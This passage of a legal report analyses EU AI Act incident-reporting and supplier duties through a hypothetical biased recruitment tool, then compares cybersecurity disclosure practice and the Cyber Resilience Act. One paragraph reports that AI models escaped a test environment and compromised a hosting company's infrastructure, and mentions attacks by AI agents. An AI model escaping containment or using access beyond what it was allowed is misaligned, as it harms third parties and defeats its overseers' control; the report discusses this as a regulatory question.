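A provider that finds the cause on the third day therefore cannot wait until the fifteenth to report. If it knows too little to complete the report in time, it may send an incomplete report first and a full one later. In the Commission's example, a provider that cannot yet tell whether an outage is irreversible should still send an initial report within the two days.

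The article leaves some doubt about whose awareness counts, because the time limits run from when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. This could mean that the deployer's awareness matters only when the deployer reports in the provider's place, or that the deadline runs from when either company knows. Under the second reading, if the agency in Lyon waited three weeks to tell the Munich firm what it had discovered, the deadline would pass before the firm knew anything. The Commission's draft counts from the provider's awareness when the provider reports, which seems fairer.

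After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under the draft, it would have to answer the authorities within 24 hours. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, and must notify the Commission immediately even if it takes none. When the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies.

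### Changing the system before telling the authorities

A provider that fixes a fault quickly may destroy evidence of what caused it. Under Article 73(6), the provider must inform the authorities, but does not need their permission, before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Read literally, the rule covers only changes made as part of an investigation. Under the Commission's draft, it covers any change that could harm the authorities' assessment, including software updates and new settings in components involved in the incident, overwriting training data, switching off monitoring tools and modifying logs. If the Munich firm wanted to delete names from CVs before sending them to the model, it should tell the authority first. It could do so in an incomplete initial report and make the change the same day. It would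 also be wise to save its old settings and a set of scores so that someone could reproduce the fault later.

The rule does not bind the US company. "The provider" in Article 73 means the provider of the high-risk system, and in the Lyon example that is the Munich firm. The US company could replace the model again two days after the Munich firm learned of the incident, and the version that caused the harm might then no longer be available to anyone outside the US company. The Munich firm would not clearly have broken the rule either, because it changed nothing.

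The Commission's list is guidance on a duty of the system provider, and guidance cannot extend that duty to another company. This is so even though a model update is arguably a "software update" to a component involved in the incident, which the list covers. At most, the list gives the Munich firm a reason to turn off automatic upgrades and pin the model version as soon as it hears of an incident. If the model provider retires that version anyway, the firm has only the outputs it has saved. The problem is much smaller with an open-weight model, because the firm can keep the model file.

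However, when one company makes both the model and the high-risk system, as with a chatbot that its maker presents as suitable for recruitment, that company is the system provider. Updating the model could then alter the system under investigation. The company could still update a faulty model used by millions of people, but it would first have to inform the authority if the update could affect the inquiry. Keeping a copy of the old version would make the inquiry much easier.

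### The Lyon failure as a timeline

Suppose that the Munich firm launches its tool in January 2028, after the high-risk rules have started to apply, and that only people in France suffer harm. The 24-hour limits below come from the Commission's draft.

- Tuesday 1 February 2028: the US company updates its model. Nobody in Lyon or Munich notices.
- Monday 6 March: a recruiter in Lyon realises that hardly anyone with certain surnames has reached a shortlist for a month. The agency has reason to suspect a risk, so it stops using the tool and warns the Munich firm and the French market surveillance authority.
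- Wednesday 8 March, 10:00: the agency finishes comparing two months of applications and concludes that the tool has discriminated. It tells the Munich firm at once and then the French authority. It has until 10:00 on Thursday to do both. There is no importer or distributor to tell, because the Munich firm sells directly to its clients.
- Thursday 9 March, 09:00: the Munich firm replies, an hour before the agency could have treated it as unreachable. The formal report remains the firm's job. Fifteen days from 8 March end on Thursday 23 March.
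- Monday 13 March: the firm runs the same CVs under different names and gets different scores. It now has at least a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, so it must report to the French authority immediately.
- Monday 20 March: the authority's seven days for taking appropriate measures end.

The 15-day limit might run from 6 March instead, which would move the deadline to 21 March. The article does not define how much a company has to know before it is "aware", and the agency's first warning may have been enough to make the company aware.

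If the firm had not replied by 10:00 on Thursday, the agency would have taken over the reporting duty. Its deadline would also have been 23 March, counting from its own discovery on 8 March. Without access to the model, it could have told the authority little beyond what it had seen in its own records.

The agency tells the French authority about the failure a week before the firm's report arrives. No reporting deadline starts to run until somebody notices the incident, so the weak point in the timeline is the five weeks between the model's update and the recruiter's discovery.

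### Victims in several countries

Now suppose agencies in Milan and Vienna use the same tool. On Tuesday 14 March, the Munich firm checks its other clients' results and finds the same pattern in Italy and Austria.

The firm must report to the authorities in France, Italy and Austria. Article 73 does not provide for a lead authority or a single report covering all three countries. If the firm does not know exactly where an incident occurred, the Commission's draft treats the deployer's place of business as the location. If the Lyon agency rejected an applicant in Brussels, the incident could therefore count as French.

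The deadline may also fall from 15 days to 2, because the incident could be a widespread infringement. Under the Act, an infringement is widespread if it harms the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it originated or where the provider is established (or the deployer, if the deployer committed it). It is also widespread if the same operator's unlawful practice causes harm in at least three member states at the same time. A case with a German provider and victims in France, Italy and Austria would meet both tests. Without the Austrian victims, it would meet only the first.

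Whether unfair hiring harms "collective interests" is less clear. The Commission's examples are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions, none of which resembles unfair hiring. But the Commission also describes a collective interest as one that a group of people shares. Applicants with certain names share an interest in equal treatment, so the Munich firm should probably assume the two-day limit applies.

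Counting from 14 March, the firm would have until Thursday 16 March. However, under the article the deadline runs from awareness of "that incident", and the firm has known about the failure in France since 8 March. On that reading the deadline was Friday 10 March, four days before the firm looked at Italy and Austria. Enforcing a deadline that expired before the firm knew the relevant facts would be harsh. But the definition includes harm that is only likely, and the firm knew from the beginning that all its clients used the same tool on the same model. An incomplete report to all three authorities by 10 March would avoid the dispute.

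### When the report goes to the AI Office

Providers of high-risk systems over which the AI Office has exclusive authority will report to that office instead of national authorities. The European Commission's *Article 75* marks this rule, in paragraph 1a, as new since the Omnibus. These are mainly systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines, and systems containing a general-purpose model developed by the same company or another in its group. The second category has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions.

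The Munich firm's tool does not fall under this rule, because another company made the model. If the recruiter in Lyon instead used the US company's own chatbot, which the company advertises for all kinds of work, including hiring, the US company would be the provider. It would report to the AI Office, with the same limits of 15, 10 and 2 days. The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the representative were in Dublin, the AI Office would pass a report about applicants in Lyon to the Irish authority, whereas under Article 73 the provider would have reported to the French one.

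If an incident had victims in France, Italy and Austria, the company would send one report to the AI Office, which already supervises its model, instead of a separate report to each country. But paragraph 1a does not require the AI Office to pass the report to those countries.

The French authority may still hear from the agency, which remains under national supervision and has its own duty to report. But it won't if the company finds the fault itself and the agency never notices. The AI Office must notify the French authority before it restricts the chatbot on the French market, but that could come much later. The French authority can also ask the AI Office to examine a suspected infringement, but the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

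### Models with systemic risk

The US company may have a reporting duty even when it supplies only the model. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must also report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. They must report without undue delay, but the article sets no number of days.

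The numbers come from Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the AI Act Service Desk. The table compares the code's deadlines for an initial report with those in Article 73.

| Harm | Provider of a high-risk system (Article 73) | Model provider that signed the code (Commitment 9) |
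|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of its weights | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, breach of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

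A signatory must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and must send a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 and made clear that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The code's deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. In the Lyon case, the US company would probably learn this only from the Munich firm, and Article 73 does not require the firm to tell it. If the firm wrote to it on 14 March 2028, the US company would have until 29 March to report to the AI Office. The Commission might know about the incident before the US company does, because the French authority must notify the Commission as soon as it receives the firm's report.

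It is also unclear what counts as a "serious incident" for a model, since the Act defines the term only for AI systems. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that other lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents at all.

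The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which has also had incidents, for details, including how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the answers, and formal investigations could open before the end of the month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A company found in breach could be fined up to 3% of its global annual turnover. These cases will test how much the AI Office expects model providers to report, but they concern attacks by AI agents, so they may reveal little about a model that quietly lowers scores inside another company's product.

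### Other reports about the same incident

Several other EU laws require incident reports, and each has its own trigger:

- NIS2, the cybersecurity directive for important services such as energy and water, requires an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.
- DORA, the law on digital resilience in finance, requires banks and other financial companies to report major IT incidents on standard forms.
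- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation that controls personal data to notify the data protection authority of a breach, normally within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

Probably none of these covers the failure in Lyon. NIS2 concerns events that compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, and the tool was running normally. A biased score is not a personal data breach either. If the tool had also sent one applicant's CV to another, the agency might have had to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, well before the AI Act's 15-day deadline. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products have also had to report certain security problems under the Cyber Resilience Act.

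Article 73(9) is meant to prevent duplicate reports. If a provider of a high-risk system in one of the Act's listed uses is already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules, it has to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. For example, a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system would report an IT failure under DORA, but would report to the AI authorities if the system rejected applicants from certain neighbourhoods. A software firm that sells the same system to banks may not be subject to DORA's reporting duty. It would then have to report every kind of serious incident under Article 73, while its customer reported the same failure under DORA.

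The Commission's draft blurs this distinction by applying the exemption to whole sectors. It concludes that for AI systems used in critical infrastructure, the AI Act requires reports only about fundamental rights. This is hard to reconcile with another passage in the draft, which tells providers to treat an irreversible outage as a serious incident under the AI Act if an operator has reported it under NIS2 and the provider's AI system caused it. If the exemption does cover whole sectors, the two-day reporting limit for critical infrastructure will rarely apply to the AI systems most likely to disrupt that infrastructure.

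For medical devices, too, the AI Act requires reports only about fundamental rights. Makers of some other products, such as toys and lifts, may have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and product law. The draft puts machinery in this group, but it predates the Omnibus, which moved machinery to separate rules. The Commission has promised to explain how the different reporting duties fit together.

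### Which duties apply now

The Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act. Article 26 is in Section 3, so the deployer's duties will not bind the agency until December 2027. Articles 73 and 75 are in Chapter IX, which kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, so it appears that the Munich firm must already report serious incidents. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives the August 2026 date, but Latvijas Banka applies the postponement to incident reporting too.

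The central bank's reading is more convincing. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in the postponed Section 1. The amended Article 111(2) also supports this reading, because its exemption for older systems covers the whole Act, including Article 73. A recruitment tool already on sale today therefore falls outside the reporting duty for now. The new duty to report to the AI Office under Article 75(1a) also depends on a system being high-risk and should follow the same dates. Lawmakers could have avoided the confusion by expressly postponing Article 73.

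Article 55(1)(c) already applies, except to older models still in their grace period. If the tool in Lyon failed today, the AI Act would not require the agency to tell the Munich firm, or the firm to tell the French authority. If the US company's model posed systemic risk, the company might have to report to the AI Office, but only if someone told it what had happened in Lyon.

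## Must the model provider help to investigate and repair?

Article 73(6) requires the Munich firm to investigate a serious incident and cooperate with the authorities, but it doesn't require the same of the firm's suppliers. Nothing in the article obliges the US company to answer the firm's emails, even though that company may be the only one with both versions of the model.

Schnurr concludes that a supplier must help with a serious incident only as far as Article 25(4) covers that help. Article 25(4) is a rule about contracts, so the supplier's duty depends largely on what the companies agreed before the incident.

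### The written agreement

Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a product or service used in it or forming part of it to specify in writing what information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the supplier will give. This assistance must reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art" and enable the system provider to comply fully with the Act. Since July 2026, the text on the AI Act Service Desk has named AI models among the things a supplier may provide.

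Investigating incidents is one of the system provider's obligations, so the agreement should cover it. The Munich firm might want a named contact at the US company, access to the old model for some months after each update, and any logs from the affected period. Article 25(4) mentions none of these. The Omnibus listed the help that the earlier provider of a system owes under Article 25(2), but it added no such list to Article 25(4). The article also sets no default terms for companies that never sign an agreement.

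Schnurr reads the duty as one the parties cannot waive, although they can decide how to fulfil it. A supplier may still refuse a request unrelated to a specific obligation of the system provider. Schnurr suggests that the system provider should be able to ask for more when the supplier's product influences the system's risks more. The Munich firm would then have a strong claim to the model provider's help, because the model produces the scores, but could ask much less of the company that supplies the tool's login page.

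The firm has a weaker claim to a repaired model. It can take corrective action by switching the tool off, going back to an earlier version or deleting names from CVs, so it would struggle to show that it needs the US company to retrain the model. Schnurr proposes that suppliers should promptly distribute updates, corrective measures and recall decisions after an incident, but they can only distribute fixes they have chosen to make. If the model poses systemic risk, the US company must reduce such risks at EU level, but slightly biased scores in one firm's product are unlikely to count as one.

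Trade secrets limit what the firm can obtain. Article 25(5) protects them under paragraphs 2 and 3, but not under paragraph 4, which covers the written agreement. Paragraph 3 is about product manufacturers and doesn't require anyone to share information, so the reference to it is probably a mistake. Meyers and colleagues treat the protection as covering the written agreement too, and Schnurr finds the same principle in the Act's recital 88. The US company could probably refuse to hand over the model's weights, but it would find it harder to justify refusing to say what changed on 1 February.

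### Open-source suppliers

Article 25(4) exempts third parties that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model. If the Munich firm uses a free software library to extract text from PDF files, the library's author doesn't have to sign an agreement with the firm, but the developer of an open-weight general-purpose model that the firm downloads is supposed to sign one.

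The developer of an open-source model without systemic risk is exempt from sending documentation to the firms that build on the model, but still needs a written agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk system on it. The developer usually doesn't know who these firms are. Under a strict reading of the rule, the Munich firm would break it by using a model whose developer never replied.

The firm needs less help in this case, since it has the model file and can test both versions itself. It may still want to know what data the developer trained the model on, or whether other users have reported the same bias.

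### What the model's documentation covers

The documentation rule in Article 53(1)(b) already applies. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems, and must keep it up to date. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do and enable them to meet their own obligations.

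The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum content:

- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into and the uses its provider permits;
- its release date, distribution methods and licence;
- its architecture, its number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs;
- the tools, instructions and infrastructure needed to integrate it;
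- where applicable, the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the provider selected and prepared it.

This information helps an engineer choose and install a model. It would be much less useful to the Munich firm in March 2028, because the annex does not require logs, reports of earlier incidents or notice that the model has changed. If the update made the documentation inaccurate, the US company would have to revise it, but would not have to tell the firm it had done so.

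The annex does not require test results either. Those belong in separate technical documentation, which the model provider must give to the AI Office and national authorities on request. An official in Paris might therefore be able to see evaluation results that the Munich firm cannot.

But the annex sets only a minimum. If the US company already knew that its model scored people differently by name, the firm could argue that it needed to understand this limitation. The argument would be stronger if the company's documentation listed recruitment among the model's intended tasks. The argument would not apply to a flaw the company had not yet discovered.

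### Direct or through the chain

Schnurr compares two ways of getting information to the provider of a high-risk system. Each supplier can send it directly, or each company can pass it to the next one in the chain. Suppose the Munich firm had built its tool on another company's chatbot, which ran on the US company's model. With direct sharing, the firm would deal with both companies separately. With chain-based sharing, it would deal only with the chatbot company, which would get what it needed from the US company.

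The wording of Article 25(4) favours direct sharing, since it mentions only agreements between the system provider and its suppliers. Schnurr nevertheless prefers the chain, because a firm cannot sign an agreement with a supplier it cannot identify. An agentic system may use several models and call outside web services while it runs, and the operators of those services may not know that they are helping to analyse job applications. Recital 88 gives the chain some support by referring to components that the provider has "incorporated" into its system.

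Passing information along the chain takes time, however, and each company may leave out something that the Munich firm needs to know.

Schnurr recommends that agreements provide for both unprompted notices of model updates and answers to requests. Requests suit investigations because only the Munich firm knows which CVs produced the strange scores and what it needs to ask. After an incident, the supplier should also share what it knows about incidents in other systems that use the same model. If a firm in Madrid had complained about the same bias in February, a message from the US company could have led the Munich firm to check its results weeks before the recruiter in Lyon noticed anything.

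Some information may be too sensitive to give to a customer. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could give it to an authority or a trusted third party instead. For example, an auditor could run the Munich firm's CVs through both versions of the model and report only the differences. The companies could arrange this by contract. Sending the information to an authority instead of the customer would need further official guidance, because the supplier owes its duty under Article 25(4) to the system provider.

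### Missing logs

The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but their providers have to keep only the logs under their control. Schnurr points out that a firm using a model through an API typically has no access to model-level logs, and that a firm using a cloud service may have only partial access.

The Munich firm can record what it sends and receives, but those records may not be enough to find the cause of a failure. During the Claude failures of August and September 2025, some requests went to the wrong servers. A customer's records would have shown a poor answer but probably not which server produced it.

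Schnurr proposes that the supplier tell the system provider whether such logs exist and share the relevant ones if the provider suspects a risk or needs them for monitoring. The firm should agree on access to the logs when it signs the contract, because the supplier may delete them before anyone notices a failure.

### Should only direct suppliers have to help?

Schnurr would limit Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider of the high-risk system "concerning that system". A supplier could also exclude high-risk uses in its terms, but it could not rely on that exclusion if it already had such a contract and had knowingly accepted the high-risk use, for example by marketing its product for that purpose.

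The table applies the article's wording and Schnurr's proposal to the three forms of supply. It assumes that the model is a general-purpose one.

| How the Munich firm gets the model | Who must agree to help, on the article's wording | Who must agree to help, under Schnurr's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| From the US company's own API | The US company | The US company, if the contract concerns the CV tool |
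| Through a cloud reseller | The US company and the reseller | The reseller, if the contract concerns the CV tool |
| As downloaded open weights | The developer | Usually nobody |

The proposal has a good reason. Without some limit, a company offering web search could acquire duties because somebody's hiring agent used it to look up a university. Schnurr also warns that suppliers facing uncertain or excessive demands may stop serving high-risk products, including medical ones that could do a lot of good.

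But it would release the company best able to explain the failure whenever the Munich firm bought the model through a reseller. The reseller might be released too, since an ordinary cloud account covers any lawful use rather than a particular CV tool. A model provider could advertise its model for recruitment, sell it only through resellers and owe the Munich firm nothing under Article 25(4). The exception for suppliers that knowingly accept high-risk uses would not apply, because it covers only suppliers with a direct contract.

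Schnurr expects resellers to obtain the necessary help through their own contracts with model providers. The firm would then depend on a contract that two much larger companies negotiated without it. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) barely addresses these upstream contracts, and that voluntary cooperation may fail during a serious incident, when it is most needed. Schnurr therefore calls for official guidance and, in some cases, mechanisms beyond contracts.

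Schnurr's own test for information requests, which looks at how much a supplier's product influences a tool's risks, may offer a better limit. A model that scores every applicant influences a hiring tool's risks far more than a web search that supplies one fact. A duty based on that influence would exclude most incidental suppliers but still cover the US company, no matter who resold its model. It would be harder to apply than a rule based on who signed a contract, and someone would still have to tell the US company about the tool.

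The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies, published the paper. Several members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported the project or gave input, but CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the contents. Microsoft, which resells models and builds products on them, has a direct interest in how far suppliers' duties extend.

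### Models without systemic risk

Meyers and colleagues found a wider gap in an earlier CERRE paper. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must monitor those models after release and report serious incidents, but other general-purpose model providers have no comparable duties, even if someone dies because of a system built on their model. Lawmakers may have wanted to spare them from monitoring their customers' products, and to give that task to companies better placed to tell whether the model or the product around it was at fault.

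The Act also does not require these model providers and the companies downstream to exchange information about serious incidents. The Munich firm does not have to tell the US company what happened in Lyon, and if the US company finds out, it does not have to warn the firm in Madrid. A written agreement under Article 25(4) could require them to exchange some of this information, but only for high-risk systems.

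The provider of a model with systemic risk reports to the authorities, but Meyers and colleagues found no specific duty to inform the companies that use the model. The AI Office could therefore know about a dangerous flaw while those companies continued to sell products containing it.

If neither the system nor the model falls under the stricter rules, the only remaining reporting duty comes from the EU's general market surveillance regulation. Under it, the system provider must tell the authorities if it has reason to believe that its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Meyers and colleagues read this duty as covering every AI system within the AI Act's scope. On that reading, if the tool in Lyon failed today, in December 2026, the Munich firm might have to report the biased scores even though the Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet.

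Amazon, Microsoft, the technology company TCS and the regulator IBPT gave this paper support or input. Its recommendations would require suppliers to cooperate more, so they do not simply serve the companies' commercial interests.

### When an authority cannot get the information

National authorities have more power than the Munich firm. Article 53(3) requires providers of general-purpose models to cooperate with these authorities and the Commission. If the French authority still cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office for help under Article 75(3).

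The authority must make "all appropriate efforts" to get the information before it asks the AI Office, and it must give reasons for its request. The AI Office then enforces access and must supply the information it considers relevant to whether the high-risk system complies with the Act, without delay and within 30 days at most.

This is slow compared with the other deadlines. The system provider must report an incident within 15 days at most, and the authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The authority may have to decide whether to restrict the tool, then wait more than three weeks to learn what the US company knows.

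In the Lyon timeline, the French authority receives the firm's report on 13 March 2028. Suppose it asks the US company for information that day, gets nothing useful and goes to the AI Office on 20 March. The AI Office has until 19 April. The agency stopped using the tool on 6 March, so a supplier that deletes its logs after 30 days would have deleted the last ones about the agency's applicants by 5 April. Well before the AI Office's deadline, someone would need to ask the supplier to preserve them.

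The authority can also ask for the AI Office's help before it reaches an impasse. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, national authorities can have the AI Office request a model's technical documentation. The Code of Practice's transparency chapter, reproduced in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), expressly covers cases where one company makes the model and another the high-risk system. Such a request can cover only what is strictly necessary for the authority's task. The developer of an open-source model without systemic risk may never have written the documentation, because the Act exempts it from that duty as well.

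Neither procedure gives the information to the Munich firm. The authority must keep what it receives confidential, so it might find that the tool broke the rules but be unable to show the firm the evidence needed to repair it.

### The missing guidance

The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for agreements under Article 25(4), free of charge. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have done so. An EU-supported group of public buyers published model clauses in March 2025. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes them as templates for public bodies buying AI systems from outside suppliers. A city council could use them in its contract with the Munich firm, but they do not cover the firm's own contract with a model provider.

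The European Commission's *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25, which covers the value chain, but the Commission does not seem to have published them yet. Article 96 sets no date for these guidelines, although it sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for another set. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among the guidance the Commission plans to issue. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only the classification of high-risk systems.

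European Parliament Research reported in October 2026 that the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models. Without them, it is harder to say what help the "generally acknowledged state of the art" requires from a model provider.

Article 25(4) will apply to recruitment tools from 2 December 2027. Schnurr reported in June 2026 that companies building on AI models were already asking their suppliers what help to expect. If the Munich firm signs a contract now for a tool it plans to launch in January 2028, it will have to draft its own incident terms and persuade the US company or the reseller to accept them.

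## How does cybersecurity divide the work between the maker of a component and the maker of a product?

Software companies faced a problem like the Munich firm's long before they used AI models. Most programs contain components that other people wrote, and a flaw in one component can expose every product built on it. Security specialists have developed customs for reporting such flaws, even between companies that have no contract, and EU law has begun to turn these customs into legal duties. These rules concern vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses an attacker can exploit, so they would not cover the biased scores in Lyon.

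### From private report to public warning

Under the usual procedure, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the people who can fix it and publishes it later on an agreed schedule.

The Munich firm uses a free library to extract text from CVs. Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially made PDF can take over any computer that opens it with this library. The researcher writes privately to the library's maintainers, who control its releases, and explains how to reproduce the attack. The maintainers triage the report by checking whether the attack works, which versions have the flaw and how urgently it needs a fix. They also get the flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which combines a year with a serial number, so that security teams in Munich and Madrid can be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

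During an embargo, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret while the maintainers write and test a fix. The embargo normally ends when the maintainers release the fix and a public description of the flaw together, because an attacker can compare the new code with the old and work out what changed. Many researchers set a deadline so that a company cannot keep a flaw secret forever by never fixing it. Google's Project Zero team allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US government-funded team at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes after 45 days, even if there is no fix.

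### One flaw in many products

After the library is fixed, the firm still has to put the new version into the Munich tool, test it and deliver it to its clients. If the firm first hears of the flaw on the day of publication, attackers learn of it at the same time and may need less time to exploit it than the firm needs to deliver the fix. An earlier warning would help, but the maintainers of a free library often don't know who uses it, and each company they tell under embargo makes a leak more likely.

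The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, published guidelines for such cases in 2020. The guidelines advise companies to know both their suppliers and the companies that build on their products, to stay in contact with both during an embargo, and to bring in a coordinator when there are too many parties or they cannot reach each other.

CERT/CC often takes this role. It looks for companies whose products may contain the flaw, gives them the technical details on a shared platform and tries to get them to agree on a publication date. It then publishes a note listing which companies have affected products, which do not, and which never answered. CERT/CC cannot force anyone to write a fix, but few companies want to appear on that list without one.

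Coordination among suppliers can work very well. In July 2008, after months of secret preparation, many of the main suppliers of software for the internet's address system released fixes on the same day for a flaw that the researcher Dan Kaminsky had found. But that software came from a fairly small group of suppliers, most of whom could be expected to respond when contacted.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep logs. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a US non-profit. In 2021 it had a flaw, called Log4Shell, that let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log a short piece of text. In the game Minecraft, an attacker could do this by typing the text into the chat.

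Chen Zhaojun of the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw privately to Apache on 24 November 2021. The details became public on 9 December, a day before Apache officially released a fix, and the internet company Cloudflare later found signs of attacks from 1 December. The fix was incomplete, so Apache released a second version on 13 December, and it had corrected two further flaws by the end of the month.

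Alibaba had followed custom by telling the maintainers first. According to Chinese media, China's industry ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry.

The volunteers could repair only Log4j itself. Every company that had built it into a product then had to release an update, and every customer had to install it. Many did not know they were using Log4j, because it was inside another component. Google researchers counted more than 35,000 Java packages that depended on the flawed code, and over 80% of them depended on it through at least one other package.

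The first fix took 16 days, but getting it into all the affected products has taken years. In 2022, the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Two years after the disclosure, the security company Veracode found versions vulnerable to Log4Shell in 2.8% of the applications it examined.

Open-weight models resemble Log4j in this respect. By contrast, the provider of a hosted model can fix a flaw at once for every customer using the version it fixes.

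### Reporting a component's flaw to its maker

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It puts most duties on the manufacturer, the company that sells the product under its own name, even if others built parts of it. Manufacturers will need a coordinated disclosure policy and will have to publish the flaws they have fixed, though they may wait until users have had a chance to install the fix.

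Article 13(6) requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, even if it is open source. The manufacturer must also deal with the flaw in its own product. If it has written a fix for the component, it must share the code or documentation with the maker or maintainer. If the Munich firm had found the PDF flaw itself, it could not have repaired its own copy without reporting the flaw, which would have left other users of the component exposed.

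Guidance on the CRA that the European Commission approved in July 2026 sets sensible limits on this duty. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer should use the maintainer's own disclosure channel if there is one. It need not report a flaw that it can confirm the maintainer already knows about, or one in a component that nobody maintains any more. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed the flexibility. It had feared that the law would impose a fixed format on open-source projects that already had their own procedures.

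Sorena's *Vulnerability handling and disclosure*, a summary of the Commission's earlier draft, adds that a manufacturer does not have to report a flaw upstream if it comes purely from how the manufacturer built the component into its product. With a PDF library, engineers can usually tell whether the flaw is in the library or in how it was built in. That would be much harder with a model that misbehaves only under one firm's instructions.

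Article 13(6) does not apply until 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for recruitment tools.

### Reporting attacks to the authorities

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in the product that a malicious actor has used. They must also report severe incidents affecting the product's security, such as an attacker planting malicious code in the manufacturer's update channel. They do not have to report a flaw that a well-meaning researcher has found and nobody has exploited, however dangerous it is.

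Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) has the full text. The manufacturer must send:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, including any measures that users can take;
- a final report, within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

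The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and the authorities may do so if it does not. A company that breaks the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Reports go through one platform to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of a single member state and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. An EU company normally reports in the country where it makes most decisions about its products' security. A company with no EU establishment reports in the country of its authorised representative or, failing that, of its importer, then its distributor, then most of its users. The CSIRT then passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is available.

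In October 2023, more than 50 security specialists warned in an open letter that this part of the law would give government agencies details of unfixed flaws, which spies could misuse and hackers could steal. The final law partly addresses this concern by letting a CSIRT delay passing on a report for security reasons and, in particularly exceptional cases, temporarily withhold the full details from ENISA. The CSIRT that first receives the report may still get it before the flaw is fixed.

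### When both makers have to report

Suppose the PDF library is a commercial product from a company in Prague, and the Munich firm's tool includes a program that recruiters install on their computers. Attackers send the agency in Lyon a CV that exploits the library and steals files.

The Munich firm investigates and is reasonably certain by 10:00 on Tuesday that attackers have used the flaw in its tool. Its early warning is due by 10:00 on Wednesday and its fuller notification by 10:00 on Friday. It tells the company in Prague, which confirms the attack at 09:00 on Thursday and so has until 09:00 on Friday to send its own early warning. The firms report to different national teams about different products, and neither report replaces the other. The authorities can tell from the CVE number that both reports concern the same flaw.

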